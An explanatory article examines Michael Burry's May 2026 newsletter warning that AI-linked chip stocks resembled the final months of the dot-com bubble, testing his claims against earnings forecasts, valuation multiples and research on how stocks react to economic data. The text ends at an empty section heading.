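# Michael Burry's May 2026 warning that the AI stock market resembled the last months of the dot-com bubble

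## What Michael Burry wrote in May 2026

In May 2026 Michael Burry, the American investor who made his name betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, warned that the rally in stocks tied to artificial intelligence had reached the last stage of a bubble. On May 8 he wrote that the market felt like the final months of the dot-com bubble, when internet and technology stocks rose well above what their expected profits could justify, before peaking in March 2000 and then collapsing. That weekend he advised readers to sell nearly all of their fastest-rising stocks, many of them shares in computer chip makers.

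Burry writes for paying subscribers, and only the openings of these posts are free. The rest reached the public through excerpts in the press. Some outlets combined the two posts, which made the comparison with 2000 and the advice to sell look like a single statement. Burry published the posts two days apart, and his advice was narrower than many headlines suggested.

### Burry and his newsletter

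Between 2005 and 2008 Burry, then a hedge-fund manager, bet against bonds backed by risky US home loans. He bought credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when borrowers fail to repay, and made money when the housing market collapsed. Michael Lewis told the story in *The Big Short*, and Christian Bale played Burry in the 2015 film. In November 2025 Burry closed his firm, Scion Asset Management, to outside investors. *Does Michael Burry Get Value Investing... or AI?* (Ren, 2025) noted that in the third quarter of that year Scion had already bet against two favourites of the AI rally, the chip designer Nvidia and the data-analysis company Palantir.

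Burry then started a paid newsletter on Substack called Cassandra Unchained, after the prophetess of Greek myth whose true warnings nobody believed. "Unchained" refers to his freedom from the rules on managing other people's money. Hedgeweek's *Michael Burry pivots into AI commentary with new blog after hedge fund* reports that he had complained these rules limited what he could say in public. The newsletter had more than 200,000 subscribers by May 2026, according to Moneywise's *The market has jumped the shark*.

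### Market terms

A stock index tracks the combined price of a group of shares. Many indexes give larger companies more weight, so a few very large ones can move the whole index. In May 2026, ten companies made up 40% of the S&P 500, the standard index of large US companies, according to Finance News Network's *Big Short Investor Flags Market Reversal*. The Nasdaq-100 covers the 100 largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, and technology companies dominate it.

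The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, or SOX, is the main index of chip stocks listed in the United States. Its 30 members include Nvidia, Broadcom, Intel, Micron and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Investors can't buy an index directly, but they can buy an exchange-traded fund such as the iShares Semiconductor ETF (SOXX), which holds chip stocks and trades like a single stock. SOXX follows a different index, so its returns are close to those of the SOX but not identical.

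Short sellers profit when a share's price falls. They borrow a share, sell it, and hope to buy it back for less before returning it. If a seller sells at $100 and the price drops to $60, the seller makes $40, minus fees. If the price rises to $250, the seller loses $150. The potential loss is unlimited because there is no limit to how high a share price can rise. A "leveraged" position uses borrowed money or contracts that magnify both gains and losses.

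A put option also gains when the price falls, but the buyer can lose no more than they paid for it. It gives the buyer the right to sell at a fixed price, called the strike, until a fixed date. Burry disclosed in a post, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Bets Against Red-Hot Chip Stocks*, that he held puts on SOXX with a $330 strike, expiring in January 2027. If SOXX trades at $250 before then, the owner of the puts can still sell at $330, but if it stays above $330, the puts expire worthless.

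The price-earnings ratio, or P/E, is the share price divided by yearly profit per share. A share that costs $300 and earns $10 a year has a P/E of 30. Trailing P/E uses past profit, and forward P/E uses forecast profit. Both are only as reliable as the profit figure used, which Burry disputes.

### May 8: the comparison with 1999–2000

Earlier that week, in *Trading Post Tuesday May 5, 2026*, Burry (2026) observed that the Nasdaq-100 had closed at a record and at its highest price-to-sales ratio ever, 6.73, meaning investors were paying $6.73 for each dollar of the companies' yearly sales. Late that Tuesday, the US government had announced the end of its offensive operations against Iran. The news surprised Burry, and he noted how little it disturbed the market.

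On Friday, May 8, Burry listened to financial radio on a long drive and afterwards wrote that he had heard "Absolutely non-stop AI." He argued that share prices were not responding to news about employment or consumer sentiment. "They are going straight up because they have been going straight up," he wrote, attributing the rise to "a two letter thesis that everyone thinks they understand", meaning AI. He compared the mood to the dot-com bubble in a line that made headlines, "Feeling like the last months of the 1999-2000 bubble." The Miami Herald's *Michael Burry has a blunt message on the stock market for 2026* (2026) gives the fullest account of the post. It adds that on the same day the S&P 500 reached a record high and the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment fell to a record low.

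Burry compared the path of the SOX semiconductor index, which had gained more than 10% that week, with its path just before the collapse of March 2000. In a post the same week, he also shared an analysis by the brokerage BTIG of the ten best performers in the Nasdaq-100. They had risen by an average of 784% over the past year, against 622% for the ten best in the year leading up to March 2000. These figures come from Sarkari Forms' *The market has jumped the shark*, a repost of a Business Insider article.

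All of this describes the market. The advice about what to do came with the next post.

### May 10–11: the advice to sell

Burry's *Short Thoughts May 10, 2026* (2026) has a Sunday date in its title, but Substack lists it as published on Monday, May 11. Press reports also give both days. Market Briefs' *Michael Burry Is Shorting AI Stocks But Tells Investors To Stay Out* (2026) dates the advice to sell to Sunday, while the Business Insider article describes an early-morning post on Monday. The advice and the grim forecast for the Nasdaq-100 almost certainly come from the same post, although the different dates could suggest two. Finance News Network summarises the opening, the forecast and the remarks on short selling as parts of a single message, and the reports that quote different passages overlap heavily.

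"The market has jumped the shark" also comes from this second post, not the one of May 8. The idiom comes from television, where it describes the moment a series passes its best and turns to stunts. Moneywise dates the phrase to May 11, and Business Insider quotes it next to lines from the free opening of "Short Thoughts". The confusion can be traced to a Fortune article of May 13, *Michael Burry, Paul Tudor Jones, and a Nobel-winner all see the same* (Tully, 2026), which attributes the phrase to "a new substack post" and in the next sentence quotes the "last months" line, which Burry wrote on May 8.

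The post opens with the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Burry admitted that he had become a meme for the number of crashes he had called, and pointed out that in the fable a wolf does come in the end. Moneywise's *'Big Short' investor Michael Burry says markets are feeling like 'the last* treats this as an admission of earlier mistakes, but Burry also listed several calls he considered correct. He blamed most of the others on reporters who, he said, had misread regulatory filings and credited him with predictions he never made. He then wrote, "Today however, I am telling," because he wanted readers to treat the May warning as a real forecast.

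Burry forecast a "complete reversal" of the Nasdaq-100. The index had risen 27% since late March, according to Finance News Network, and a narrow group of chip and memory stocks accounted for most of the gain. Burry included charts of the 1929 and 2000 peaks and the falls that followed, and labelled each peak "You are here." He speculated that the conflict with Iran, the surge in oil prices or trouble spreading through private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks, could set off the decline.

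He also argued that stocks were more expensive than they looked. The Nasdaq-100's P/E was about 30 on the usual figures, but Burry put it at 43 because Wall Street might be overstating profits at the fastest-growing companies "by more than 50%", as quoted in The Star's *‘The Big Short’ investor warns of stock crash* (2026). A P/E of 43 instead of 30 would mean that profits for the whole index were about 30% lower than the usual figure. City AM's *Big Short guru* reports an overstatement of "as much as 50 per cent", which turns Burry's lower bound into an upper bound.

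The most widely shared passage of the post was "the scene of the bloody car crash, minutes before it happens". *Michael Burry Warns Of A Complete Reversal Of Nasdaq 100* (Jain, 2026) had quoted it by 10:20 a.m. New York time on Monday. Burry did not mean "minutes" literally. He was very confident that prices would end up much lower, but elsewhere in the post he allowed that the rally might first go on for "another week, month, three months or year".

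Under the motto "reject greed", Burry told readers to "reduce positions almost entirely" in any stock going parabolic, meaning that its price was rising at an ever faster rate. For technology stocks in general, he recommended the milder step of reducing exposure. Moneywise applied "almost entirely" to red-hot chip stocks, which is a fair guess at what Burry had in mind, but the rule as Market Briefs reports it covered parabolic stocks in any industry. He did not tell anyone to leave the stock market, and in the same post he said he had kept most of his money in ordinary shares for almost his whole career.

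"Shorting is not the answer," Burry wrote, adding that most people should never do it. He said that put options had become expensive and that a short seller who turned out to be right could still suffer "significant pain" along the way. He advised readers to raise cash and wait, but disclosed "a significant leveraged short position" of his own.

### The argument in steps

The two posts deal mostly with prices and contain only part of Burry's reasoning, which he never set out as a chain of premises. Apart from the claim about overstated profits, his case that the AI business itself will disappoint is in other posts. *Foundations* (Burry, 2026), posted on March 3, refers readers to several of them for his "fundamental arguments", including his first Substack post, which was about what he calls the "supply side gluttony" of the AI build-out. *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is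 the Cisco equivalent* (Rogelberg, 2025) describes that first post's central comparison, between Nvidia and Cisco, which sold much of the equipment for the early internet and whose shares crashed with the dot-com bubble.

A related complaint concerns accounting. Burry holds that the hyperscalers, the few companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta that build the largest data centers, inflate their profits. When such a company buys chips, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use them, a practice called depreciation. The longer the assumed life, the smaller the cost in any one year and the higher the reported profit. A value investor quoted by Fortune (2025) argued that longer lives make little sense now that Nvidia releases new chips every 12 to 18 months instead of every two years. (The same investor owned no technology stocks and stood to gain if their valuations fell.)

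On May 22, two weeks after the warning, Burry (2026) returned to the demand for chips in *The Heretic’s Guide to AI’s Stars Part III*. He granted that demand for Nvidia's products was strong, but argued that it came from a small group of buyers and that a phase of training and benchmarking AI models "that will not last" was distorting their orders. He compared the effect to a bullwhip, the supply-chain term for how a modest swing in final demand grows into ever larger swings in orders further up the chain. If he is right, Nvidia's suppliers and the lenders who finance data centers are exposed along with Nvidia.

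With those posts included, the argument runs as follows:

1. Stocks no longer respond to economic data, such as figures on jobs or consumer sentiment.
2. They rise because they have been rising.
3. Their path matches that of the last months before March 2000.
4. The profits and the spending beneath them will not last.
5. Therefore, investors should sell now: almost all of their parabolic stocks, and some of their other technology stocks.

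Stocks that don't respond to economic data aren't necessarily mispriced, since chip companies could be earning enough to justify a rally in a weak economy. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim about profits and spending, which the May 8 post barely mentions. Only the comparison to early 2000 bears directly on timing, and Burry weakened it by allowing for another year of gains. An investor who sold in May could then miss a large rise and still see the forecast come true.

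Burry wrote that anyone who keeps holding stocks like these is "betting on one's own ability to jump off at or near the top". On that view, the date of the peak matters little because few people will recognise it when it comes. Whether the advice to sell now is sound then depends on how far prices would fall, how much they might rise first, and how quickly a holder could get out.

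## Why chip stocks had risen about 65% by May 8

Burry blamed the rally on momentum and a shared faith in AI. But over the same months, chip companies reported much higher profits and analysts raised their profit forecasts steeply. From the end of 2025 to May 8, 2026, those forecasts rose roughly as fast as share prices, or faster. Almost all of the rise in prices came after March 30, however, and over those last six weeks prices probably rose faster than the forecasts.

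### The path of the index

The SOX ended 2025 at 7,083.13. The newsletter post *Red Hot SOX* (2026) reports that it had gained 66.2% for the year by the close on May 8, which implies a close between 11,769 and 11,776. Its twelve-month gain was 163.6%. Broader indexes rose much less. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) shows that by the same day the S&P 500 was up 8.1% for the year and the Nasdaq Composite, which covers nearly every share on the Nasdaq exchange, was up 12.9%.

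The SOX closed at 8,320.4 in late January, up 17% for the year, then fell 3.9% the next day, according to the price page *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (SOX) Live*. By the end of March it had lost nearly all of that 17% gain.

SOXX, the chip-stock fund, hit its low of $309.79 on March 30, only about 3% above its price at the end of 2025, according to *Semiconductor ETFs Have Never Had a Run Like This* (sumit, 2026). The SOX was probably even closer to its starting point. On May 8, Reuters (2026) put its gain since the end of March at 55%, so it must have finished March near 7,600. A version of the index that weights every company equally had jumped 6.5% on the last day of March, according to FRED's *PHLX Semiconductor Equal Weighted Net Total Return Index (NASDAQESOXNR)* (2026). If the main index moved by a similar amount, it closed on March 30 at a little over 7,100. All of the year's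 gain, give or take a few points, therefore came in the 28 trading days from March 31 to May 8.

The index rose on each of the first 18 of those days, the longest run of gains in its history. The previous record was 15 days, in 2014, when chip stocks returned only about 7% over the run, according to Opening Bell Daily. This time SOXX rose 42% in the first 17 days. The SOX passed 10,000 on the seventeenth day, April 23. On April 24, Reuters' *US chipmakers hit record highs as Intel turbocharges AI rally* (2026) reported that it was up more than 47% for the year.

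The run ended on Monday, April 27, when SOXX fell 2%. Burry had disclosed his put options on the fund after the close on Friday, and Benzinga's *Michael Burry Just Did Another 'Big Short'* (2026) found no other news about the sector to explain the drop. It also noted that seven of the fund's holdings were due to report results that week, which is enough reason for some investors to take profits after 18 days of gains. April was still the SOX's best month on record, and by Friday, May 1, the index stood near 10,600, almost 40% above its level at the end of March.

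The SOX gained another 11.1% the following week, according to Briefing.com's *Weekly Wrap* (2026), while the S&P 500 gained 2.3%. The SOX slipped 0.6% on Monday, rose 4.4% on Tuesday and 4.5% on Wednesday, lost 2.7% on Thursday, and rose about 5.5% on Friday, the day of Burry's long drive.

### The companies that led

Nvidia, the company most people associate with AI chips, was not among the biggest risers. The table compares closing prices on May 8 with those in late January, when the SOX was already up 13% for the year.

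| | Late January | May 8 | Gain since late January | Gain in the week to May 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $46.47 | $124.90 | 169% | 25% |
| AMD | $236.73 | $455.19 | 92% | 26% |
| Micron | $414.88 | $746.79 | 80% | 38% |
| Nvidia | $191.13 | about $215 | 13% | 8% |
| SOX | 7,998.5 | about 11,770 | 47% | 11% |

Intel and AMD make processors, and AMD also sells AI chips that compete with Nvidia's. Micron makes memory chips. Sandisk, which makes flash chips for storage, rose 32% in the week to May 8. The *Weekly Wrap* does not list Broadcom, another large member of the index, among the week's big risers.

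Real Investment Advice's *parabolic semiconductor rally is pricing in 2028 already* treats this ranking as evidence against the rally. By its count, Micron had risen 1,000% and AMD 450%, against 140% for Nvidia, "the company that actually owns the AI capex story". If profits were driving the rally, it argues, the companies with the clearest demand would have risen most, but the previous year's laggards did instead. The objection is reasonable, but it overlooks how greatly a shortage affects memory makers' profits.

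### Data-center spending and the memory shortage

A large part of a hyperscaler's data center budget goes on chips, so when it plans to spend more, sales will probably rise at chipmakers such as Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and Micron. In its first-quarter results, Meta raised its planned capital expenditure for 2026 to a range starting at $125 billion, according to the Chinese-language newsletter samuel6788. Meta's revenue for that quarter was $56.3 billion, so even the bottom of the range was more than half of a year's revenue at that rate.

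Investors already knew that such budgets were large, but they doubted that anyone would pay enough for AI to justify them. The investment firm Neuberger Berman argues in its *CIO Weekly Perspectives* that evidence of this demand arrived in the spring. Its analysts estimated that the AI company Anthropic's annual recurring revenue, meaning current sales projected over a full year, grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion by April. (The firm describes this as $1–2 billion of new revenue every week, but that is the weekly increase in the annual rate. Actual sales at a rate of $30 billion a year are less than $600 million a week.) Companies outside the hyperscalers also benefited from the demand. On May 8 the cloud company Akamai announced a smaller deal in which a leading AI developer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, committed to spend $1.8 billion with it over seven years.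 Akamai's shares rose 27%.

AI data centers also need large amounts of DRAM, the fast memory that holds whatever a processor is working on, because a processor can only work as fast as data reaches it. They use flash memory for long-term storage. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, and they can't expand quickly because a new factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. When demand jumps, supply barely changes for a while, so the main effect is higher prices.

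When chip prices rise and costs don't, profits grow by a larger percentage at companies with thin margins. Suppose two companies each sell $100 of chips, one with costs of $90 and the other with costs of $40. A 20% price increase triples the first company's profit, from $10 to $30, and raises the second's by a third, from $60 to $80. In a shortage, then, the shares of companies with thin margins should rise the most, so their lead over Nvidia doesn't by itself show that investors had stopped caring about profits.

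The combined accounts of the SOX's members show the same mechanism on a larger scale. *SOX index pauses for breath ahead of Nvidia results after massive surge* (Mould, 2026) reports that their sales rose 30% in 2025, to $784 billion, while their net profit rose 61%, to $269 billion. These figures imply that sales grew by about $181 billion and profit by about $102 billion, or about 56 cents of extra profit for each extra dollar of sales. Analysts expected worldwide chip sales to grow by almost two thirds in 2026, to $1.3 trillion.

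The best evidence of the shortage is Mould's report that the three big DRAM makers were drawing up two-year contracts with their customers. Buyers have little reason to commit for so long unless they fear they won't get enough memory. The rise in South Korean shares also fits a shortage. That market, where Samsung and SK Hynix are by far the largest companies, had risen 77.9% for the year by the time *Red Hot SOX* was published, more than the SOX itself. Such shortages have ended in gluts before, and falling prices reduce profits as sharply as rising prices increase them.

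### First-quarter results

Quarterly reports in late April helped lift chip stocks. Texas Instruments rose more than 15% on April 23 after its report, according to gmt8press' *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index is currently up 1.8%*. The company mostly sells simple chips for factories and cars, so the rise suggests that the recovery had spread beyond AI. The next day, the whole sector rose on Intel's revenue forecast, which was much stronger than analysts had expected. Intel's shares were up more than 80% for April and at their highest level since August 2000, according to Benzinga's *Nasdaq 100 Hits Best 4-Week Rally Since 2020* (2026).

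AMD reported after the close on May 5. Its shares rose 18.6% the next day as brokers raised their ratings, and the chip designer Arm, which had not yet reported, rose 13.6%. The SOX closed that Wednesday at 11,472.75, according to Central News Agency's *AMD's Strong Earnings Drive Chip Stocks, US Markets Close Higher* (2026). Companies outside technology also had good results. Reuters' *S&P 500 and Nasdaq notch records, boosted by AI and earnings optimism* (2026) reported on May 8 that first-quarter profits across the S&P 500 were up nearly 29%.

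Some of the largest moves that week had little to do with reported profits. Intel rose 13% on Tuesday after Bloomberg reported that Apple might buy chips from it. It rose another 14% on Friday after The Wall Street Journal reported that it had secured a contract to make chips for Apple's next devices. Investors were largely paying twice for the same news. Friday's rise alone added about $66 billion to Intel's market value, which passed $540 billion, according to Hwang in *S&P 500, Nasdaq Close at Fresh Records*. A contract for future devices brings in little profit for some time, and Intel was still trying to establish itself in the difficult business of making chips for other companies. The effect of a shortage on thin margins may explain much of Micron's rise, but it explains much less of Intel's.

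Micron's 38% gain that week is harder to explain because the company published no results. The stock rose 11% on Tuesday, and the Korea Economic Daily headline *Micron Jumps 11% on 'This Time Is Different' Call* links that rise to an optimistic call on the stock. Analysts seldom raise their profit forecasts by a third in five days, so much of the week's gain probably came from investors paying more for the profits they already expected.

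### Relief over Iran and oil

The conflict with Iran had been holding down share prices, partly by making oil more expensive. Expensive oil raises inflation, which leads investors to expect interest rates to stay high. Higher rates reduce what investors will pay today for profits expected years from now, and those profits make up much of a fast-growing chip company's value. The war's threat to the world economy also made investors less willing to hold risky shares.

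The week to May 8 is a small test of how much oil prices affected chip stocks. On Monday, after Iranian missile attacks, US crude oil rose 4.4% to $106.28 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds rose 0.07 percentage points, and the SOX slipped. On Wednesday, as hopes of a peace deal grew, oil fell 6.8%, the yield fell 0.06 points, and the SOX gained 4.5%. The moves on both days are what one would expect if oil were driving chip stocks.

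The rest of the week fits this explanation less well. Micron and Sandisk each gained about 6% on Monday, during the oil scare. On Wednesday, investors were also responding to AMD's results. On Friday the United States and Iran were exchanging fire in the Strait of Hormuz and oil edged up, yet the SOX had its best day of the week. Ten-year yields fell only 0.02 points over the week, far too little to explain an 11% rise in chip stocks.

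The comparison with the wider market also suggests that relief over Iran explains only part of that week's rise in chip stocks. Lower oil prices should help most companies, many of them more than chip makers. Even if relief caused all of the S&P 500's 2.3% gain that week, and chip stocks move twice as much as the market, it would account for less than half of the SOX's gain. Relief probably mattered more in April, when Benzinga credited the extension of the US-Iran ceasefire with allowing the chip rally to resume.

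### How much of the rise was profit

A share price equals expected profit per share times the forward P/E, or multiple. A $250 share with an expected profit of $10 can rise to $300 because analysts now expect $12, or because investors now pay 30 times the same $10 instead of 25. Changes in the two parts multiply together:

change in price = change in expected profit × change in multiple

On May 8, the SOX was 1.66 times its December 31 level. If the multiple is known at both dates, dividing 1.66 by the ratio of the later multiple to the earlier one gives the change in expected profit.

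Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya gave the most direct estimate in late May, concluding that "the move is earnings-led," according to Webull. Arya put the SOX at about 25.6 times expected profit, roughly the same as at the start of the year and below earlier peaks near 30. On that estimate, higher profit forecasts explain the entire rise.

A figure from December points to an even larger role for profits. Stacy Rasgon of the brokerage Bernstein, quoted in gmt8press' *Bernstein* (2025), put Nvidia at about 25 times expected profit, 13% below the multiple of the SOX. That implies a multiple of about 28.7 for the index. For May there is also a second estimate besides Arya's, since Mould calculated that the index was trading at 26 times the profits forecast for 2026. The possible pairings give these results:

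| Source for December, then May | Multiple in December | Multiple in May | Change in multiple | Implied rise in expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America for both | 25.6 | 25.6 | none | 66% |
| Bernstein, then Bank of America | 28.7 | 25.6 | −11% | 86% |
| Bernstein, then Mould | 28.7 | 26 | −9% | 83% |

The last two rows use calculations by different firms, which may average the 30 companies differently, so the fall in the multiple could be an artefact. Bank of America's comparison is more consistent, but "expected profit" usually means profit over the next twelve months, and that period moved between the two dates. At the end of December it covered 2026. By May 8 it included more than four months of 2027, which analysts expected to be a much better year. Mould's multiples of 26 for 2026 and 19 for 2027 imply profit growth of about 37% between the two years. The later period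 would therefore have raised expected profit by about 13% even if analysts had not changed their forecasts.

Without that effect, the 66% rise in the first row becomes a rise of about 47% in the forecasts themselves and a 13% increase in what investors paid for a given year's profits (1.47 × 1.13 ≈ 1.66). The third row doesn't have this problem because it compares forecasts for 2026 at both dates. Even on the less favourable calculation, raised forecasts were by far the larger part of the year's gain.

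Nvidia shows how much the choice of year can matter. Suppose that Bernstein's multiple of 25 still applied in late January, when the shares closed at $191.13. Investors were then expecting a profit of $7.65 a share. On May 26 the shares closed at $214.86, according to the price page *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (SOX)*, almost the same as on May 8. Bank of America put them at 17.5 times profits for 2027, or $12.28 a share. The calculation seems to show a 61% rise in expected profit and a 30% fall in the multiple:

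1.12 = 1.61 × 0.70

But the first profit figure is for roughly 2026 and the second is for 2027. If Nvidia's profits were to grow by the same 37% as those of the whole index, $12.28 in 2027 corresponds to about $8.96 in 2026. Expected profit then rose by 17% and the multiple fell by only 4%, to 24:

1.12 = 1.17 × 0.96

In both versions, Nvidia's shares rose because of higher forecasts and had become cheaper relative to those forecasts, though they look much cheaper in the first version.

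HB Wealth's *Is a Bubble Set to Burst in Semis Depends on Earnings Hype* (2026) is less reassuring over a longer period. It finds that the SOX rose 296% over five years while actual earnings rose 84%, so investors were paying more than twice as much for each dollar of past profit as they had five years before. The earnings figure looks low next to Mould's, since a 61% rise in 2025 alone would leave only about 14% for the other four years. The two firms presumably measure profit differently, but this doesn't change the general point that prices grew faster than profits. HB Wealth says that prices had also outpaced expected earnings over the five years, and that further gains would depend on analysts raising their forecasts again. The 2026 rise was "earnings-led" in the sense that prices rose together with forecasts of profits that were mostly still to come.

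The timing of the rise within the year fits Burry's account better than the full-year figures do. By March 30 the SOX was back near its starting point, even though analysts had presumably been raising their forecasts since January, so the multiple must have fallen. This is consistent with Neuberger Berman's account that, before the rally began, chip companies could already see strong demand well into 2027 but investors remained sceptical. If forecasts rose at a steady pace from January to May, they were already up about 42% at the low, and the multiple had dropped from 25.6 to about 18. In the 65% rise that followed, higher forecasts would account for a gain of only 17%, compounded by a 41% gain from the multiple's return to 25.6.

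Forecasts probably did not rise steadily, because analysts revise them most during results season, much of which fell in late April and early May. If two thirds of the upgrades came after March 30, forecasts rose by about 40% during the rally and the multiple by about 18%. Opening Bell Daily wrote on April 23 that prices had outpaced fundamentals, although forecasts for SOXX's largest holdings had "indeed moved higher" over the month. Relief over the war, stronger evidence of AI demand and momentum can all raise the multiple after a sharp fall. Leveraged funds and options may have made the recovery faster than any of these would have alone.

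## Whether stocks had stopped responding to economic data

The weakest part of Burry's argument is his claim that stocks had stopped responding to economic data. *Michael Burry Warns of Dot-Com Bubble Repeat* (Raghunath, 2026) quotes him as writing on May 8, "Stocks are not up or down because of jobs or consumer sentiment." He was probably right about that day, but economic data explains little of the market's movement on most days, whether or not there is a bubble. Stocks also appeared to react to jobs reports later in 2026.

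### Jobs and sentiment on May 8

At 8:30 that morning the US government reported that employers had added 115,000 jobs in April, about twice as many as economists had expected. The consensus forecast was 62,000 in the poll cited in Fox Business' *US economy added 115,000 jobs in April, beating expectations* (2026), or 55,000 according to Raghunath. The result was within the range of individual forecasts, which ran from a loss of 15,000 jobs to a gain of 150,000, according to NTD's *US Job Growth Beats Expectations in April, Adding 115,000 Jobs* (2026). Unemployment stayed at 4.3%, as forecast.

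The report was better than expected, but it wasn't strong. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), a monthly change in jobs has to be at least about 122,000 to be statistically significant, so employment may have barely grown. Revisions took 16,000 jobs off the February and March totals, and the number of people working part time who wanted full-time work rose by 445,000.

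Hourly pay rose 0.2% in April and 3.6% from a year earlier. Economists had forecast 0.3% and 3.8%, according to PWS's *Nonfarm Payrolls Jump By 115,000 In April, Smashing 62,000 Estimate*. Slow wage growth is bad for workers, but it can help share prices because it holds down companies' costs and makes the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, less likely to raise interest rates.

Later that morning the University of Michigan published its preliminary consumer sentiment index for May, which fell from 49.8 to 48.2, a record low, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Consumer Sentiment Falls to Record Low on Inflation Angst* (2026). Share prices already reflect what investors expect, so a new figure should move them only to the extent that it differs from the forecast. Economists had forecast 49.3 (CME Group, 2026), so the surprise was 1.1 points. The survey's director, Joanne Hsu, called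 sentiment "essentially unchanged", according to FEA's *University of Michigan Releases Preliminary Results of Its Consumer Sentiment Index* (2026).

The S&P 500 closed that day at a record 7,398.93, up 0.84%. Burry read the record as a sign that investors were ignoring bad news. But that morning's good jobs news was a bigger surprise than the bad news, so investors who were paying attention to both could also have pushed stocks up.

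### How reporters explained the record

WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 5/8/2026* (2026) attributed the record mainly to the jobs report. Reuters attributed it mainly to AI stocks, and secondarily to company profits and the jobs report. Financial News' *‘The Big Short’ Burry says the market feels like the final stage* (2026) suggested that investors gave jobs more weight than consumer sentiment because they hoped the oil prices depressing households would fall once the war with Iran ended.

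The winners and losers are better evidence than any of these explanations, and they mostly support Burry. Technology shares in the S&P 500 rose 2.7%, while utilities fell 0.9% and, across the index, 1.4 stocks fell for every one that rose. Technology was the only sector that beat the index, according to Sherwood News' *Stocks close at new records, led by chip stocks*. The sector made up about a third of the S&P 500 in February, The Financial Express (2026) reported. A 2.7% rise in a third of the index adds 0.9 percentage points to it, slightly more than its whole gain, so the rest of the index must have fallen by about 0.1% on average.

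If relief about jobs had driven the record, banks, retailers and manufacturers should have gained too. But oil prices rose that day, which may have cancelled out some of the relief, and the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies that depend heavily on the domestic economy, did gain.

### Measuring the response to news

To separate the effect of a release from everything else that happens in a day, economists look at a short period around it. They first express the surprise in standard deviations, a measure of how far results usually fall from forecasts:

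surprise = (actual − forecast) / standard deviation of past surprises

They then use a regression, which fits a straight line through many past releases, to estimate how far prices typically move for each unit of surprise:

return in the window = β × surprise + other influences

A β of zero would mean that stocks on average don't respond to that kind of news. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated β for 16 economic indicators as part of a test of AI forecasts. Its window runs from five minutes before a release to 30 minutes after it, which is too short for much other news to arrive. Because the government publishes the jobs report before the stock exchange opens, the study used S&P 500 futures, contracts that follow the index and trade almost around the clock.

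The data cover 2,163 release times from January 2010 to October 2025. A jobs figure one standard deviation above forecast raised the futures by 4.9 basis points, or 0.049%. A surprise of the same size in consumer-price inflation had the largest effect, lowering the futures by 11.2 basis points. A survey of manufacturers had the second-largest, raising them by 10.4. The unemployment rate lowered them by an estimated 1.5 basis points, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

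Suppose that the standard deviation of past jobs surprises is 75,000, an assumed round figure. The jobs report of May 8 then gives:

surprise = (115,000 − 62,000) / 75,000 = 0.71

expected return = 4.9 × 0.71 = 3.5 basis points

The S&P 500 rose 0.84% that day, or 62 points. A normal response to the jobs report would account for about 4% of that gain, or less than 3 points.

Other estimates are higher. Pinchuk (2022), in *Monetary Uncertainty as a Determinant of the Response of Stock Market*, studied releases from 1997 to 2019. For the four most influential releases about economic growth, including jobs and consumer confidence, good news of one standard deviation raised stocks by 11 to 25 basis points. At the top of that range, the jobs report would have added about 18 basis points on May 8, a fifth of the day's gain. Disappointing consumer confidence would have lowered stocks by at most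 25 basis points, even if the miss had been a full standard deviation.

The S&P 500 could easily have closed at a record on May 8 whether or not investors were paying attention to the data. Burry's sentence about jobs and sentiment would have been true of many ordinary days in the previous 15 years. Even within the short windows he studied, Pinchuk found that surprises in the data explained only 9–20% of price movements.

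The premise is evidence of a bubble only if stocks had become less responsive to economic data than they used to be. Zhao and colleagues' estimates can't settle whether this happened, because they average almost 16 years of data and end before the 2026 rally. Nobody could have settled it by May either, because a year of jobs reports is too little data to tell a normal response from none. The standard error of their β for jobs is 1.5 basis points, based on about 190 monthly reports. With only 12 reports, it would be about four times as large, or 6 basis points, which is more than the β itself.

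Earlier research also found a weak link between economic news and stock prices. *When does the stock market listen to economic news?* (2014) cites a 2002 study by Flannery and Protopapadakis that found no significant effect on stock prices from news about unemployment, industrial production or national output. The 2014 paper allowed the response to vary with how good or bad the news was, and found that the effect came mostly from the very worst announcements. If that still holds, the mild surprises of May 8 were a poor test of whether stocks had stopped responding to economic data, since stocks that didn't react to them could still have fallen sharply on a terrible jobs report.

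### Why good news can lower share prices

The same news can also push stocks in opposite directions at different times. *The Stock Market's Reaction to Unemployment News* (Boyd, Hu and Jagannathan, 2005) found that news of rising unemployment usually lifts stocks when the economy is growing and lowers them when it is shrinking. Unemployment news carries information about future profits, interest rates, and the extra return investors will demand for holding risky shares. A follow-up, *The Stock Market's Reaction to Unemployment News, Stock-Bond Return Correlations* (Boyd, Jagannathan and Liu, 2006), confirmed the result and found that interest rates matter most in expansions and profits in contractions.

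Pinchuk uses a simple formula that shows how these effects compete:

share price = expected dividend / (interest rate + risk premium)

The risk premium is the extra return for holding shares. If a share's expected dividend is $4, the interest rate is 4% and the risk premium is 4%, its price is $4 / 0.08 = $50. Suppose good economic news raises the expected dividend by 2%, to $4.08. If the interest rate doesn't change, the share rises to $51. If investors conclude that the Federal Reserve will raise rates and the interest rate goes up to 4.2%, the price falls to $4.08 / 0.082, or $49.76.

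Pinchuk disagrees with Boyd and colleagues, arguing that the stage of the business cycle has little effect on how stocks respond to economic news once one accounts for how uncertain investors are about the Federal Reserve's next moves. When investors expect steady rates, good news mainly raises their profit forecasts, so stocks rise. If rates could easily change, good news can also lead investors to expect higher rates, which can cancel or even reverse the gain.

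On either account, a β close to zero can be misleading, because strong reactions in both directions may average out to nothing. Pinchuk's version also fits May 8 well. Traders expected the Federal Reserve to leave rates alone until the end of the year, according to Reuters, so good news about jobs posed little threat to share prices. (The result from 2005 doesn't apply directly, since it concerns changes in unemployment and the rate had not moved.)

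### Jobs reports after May

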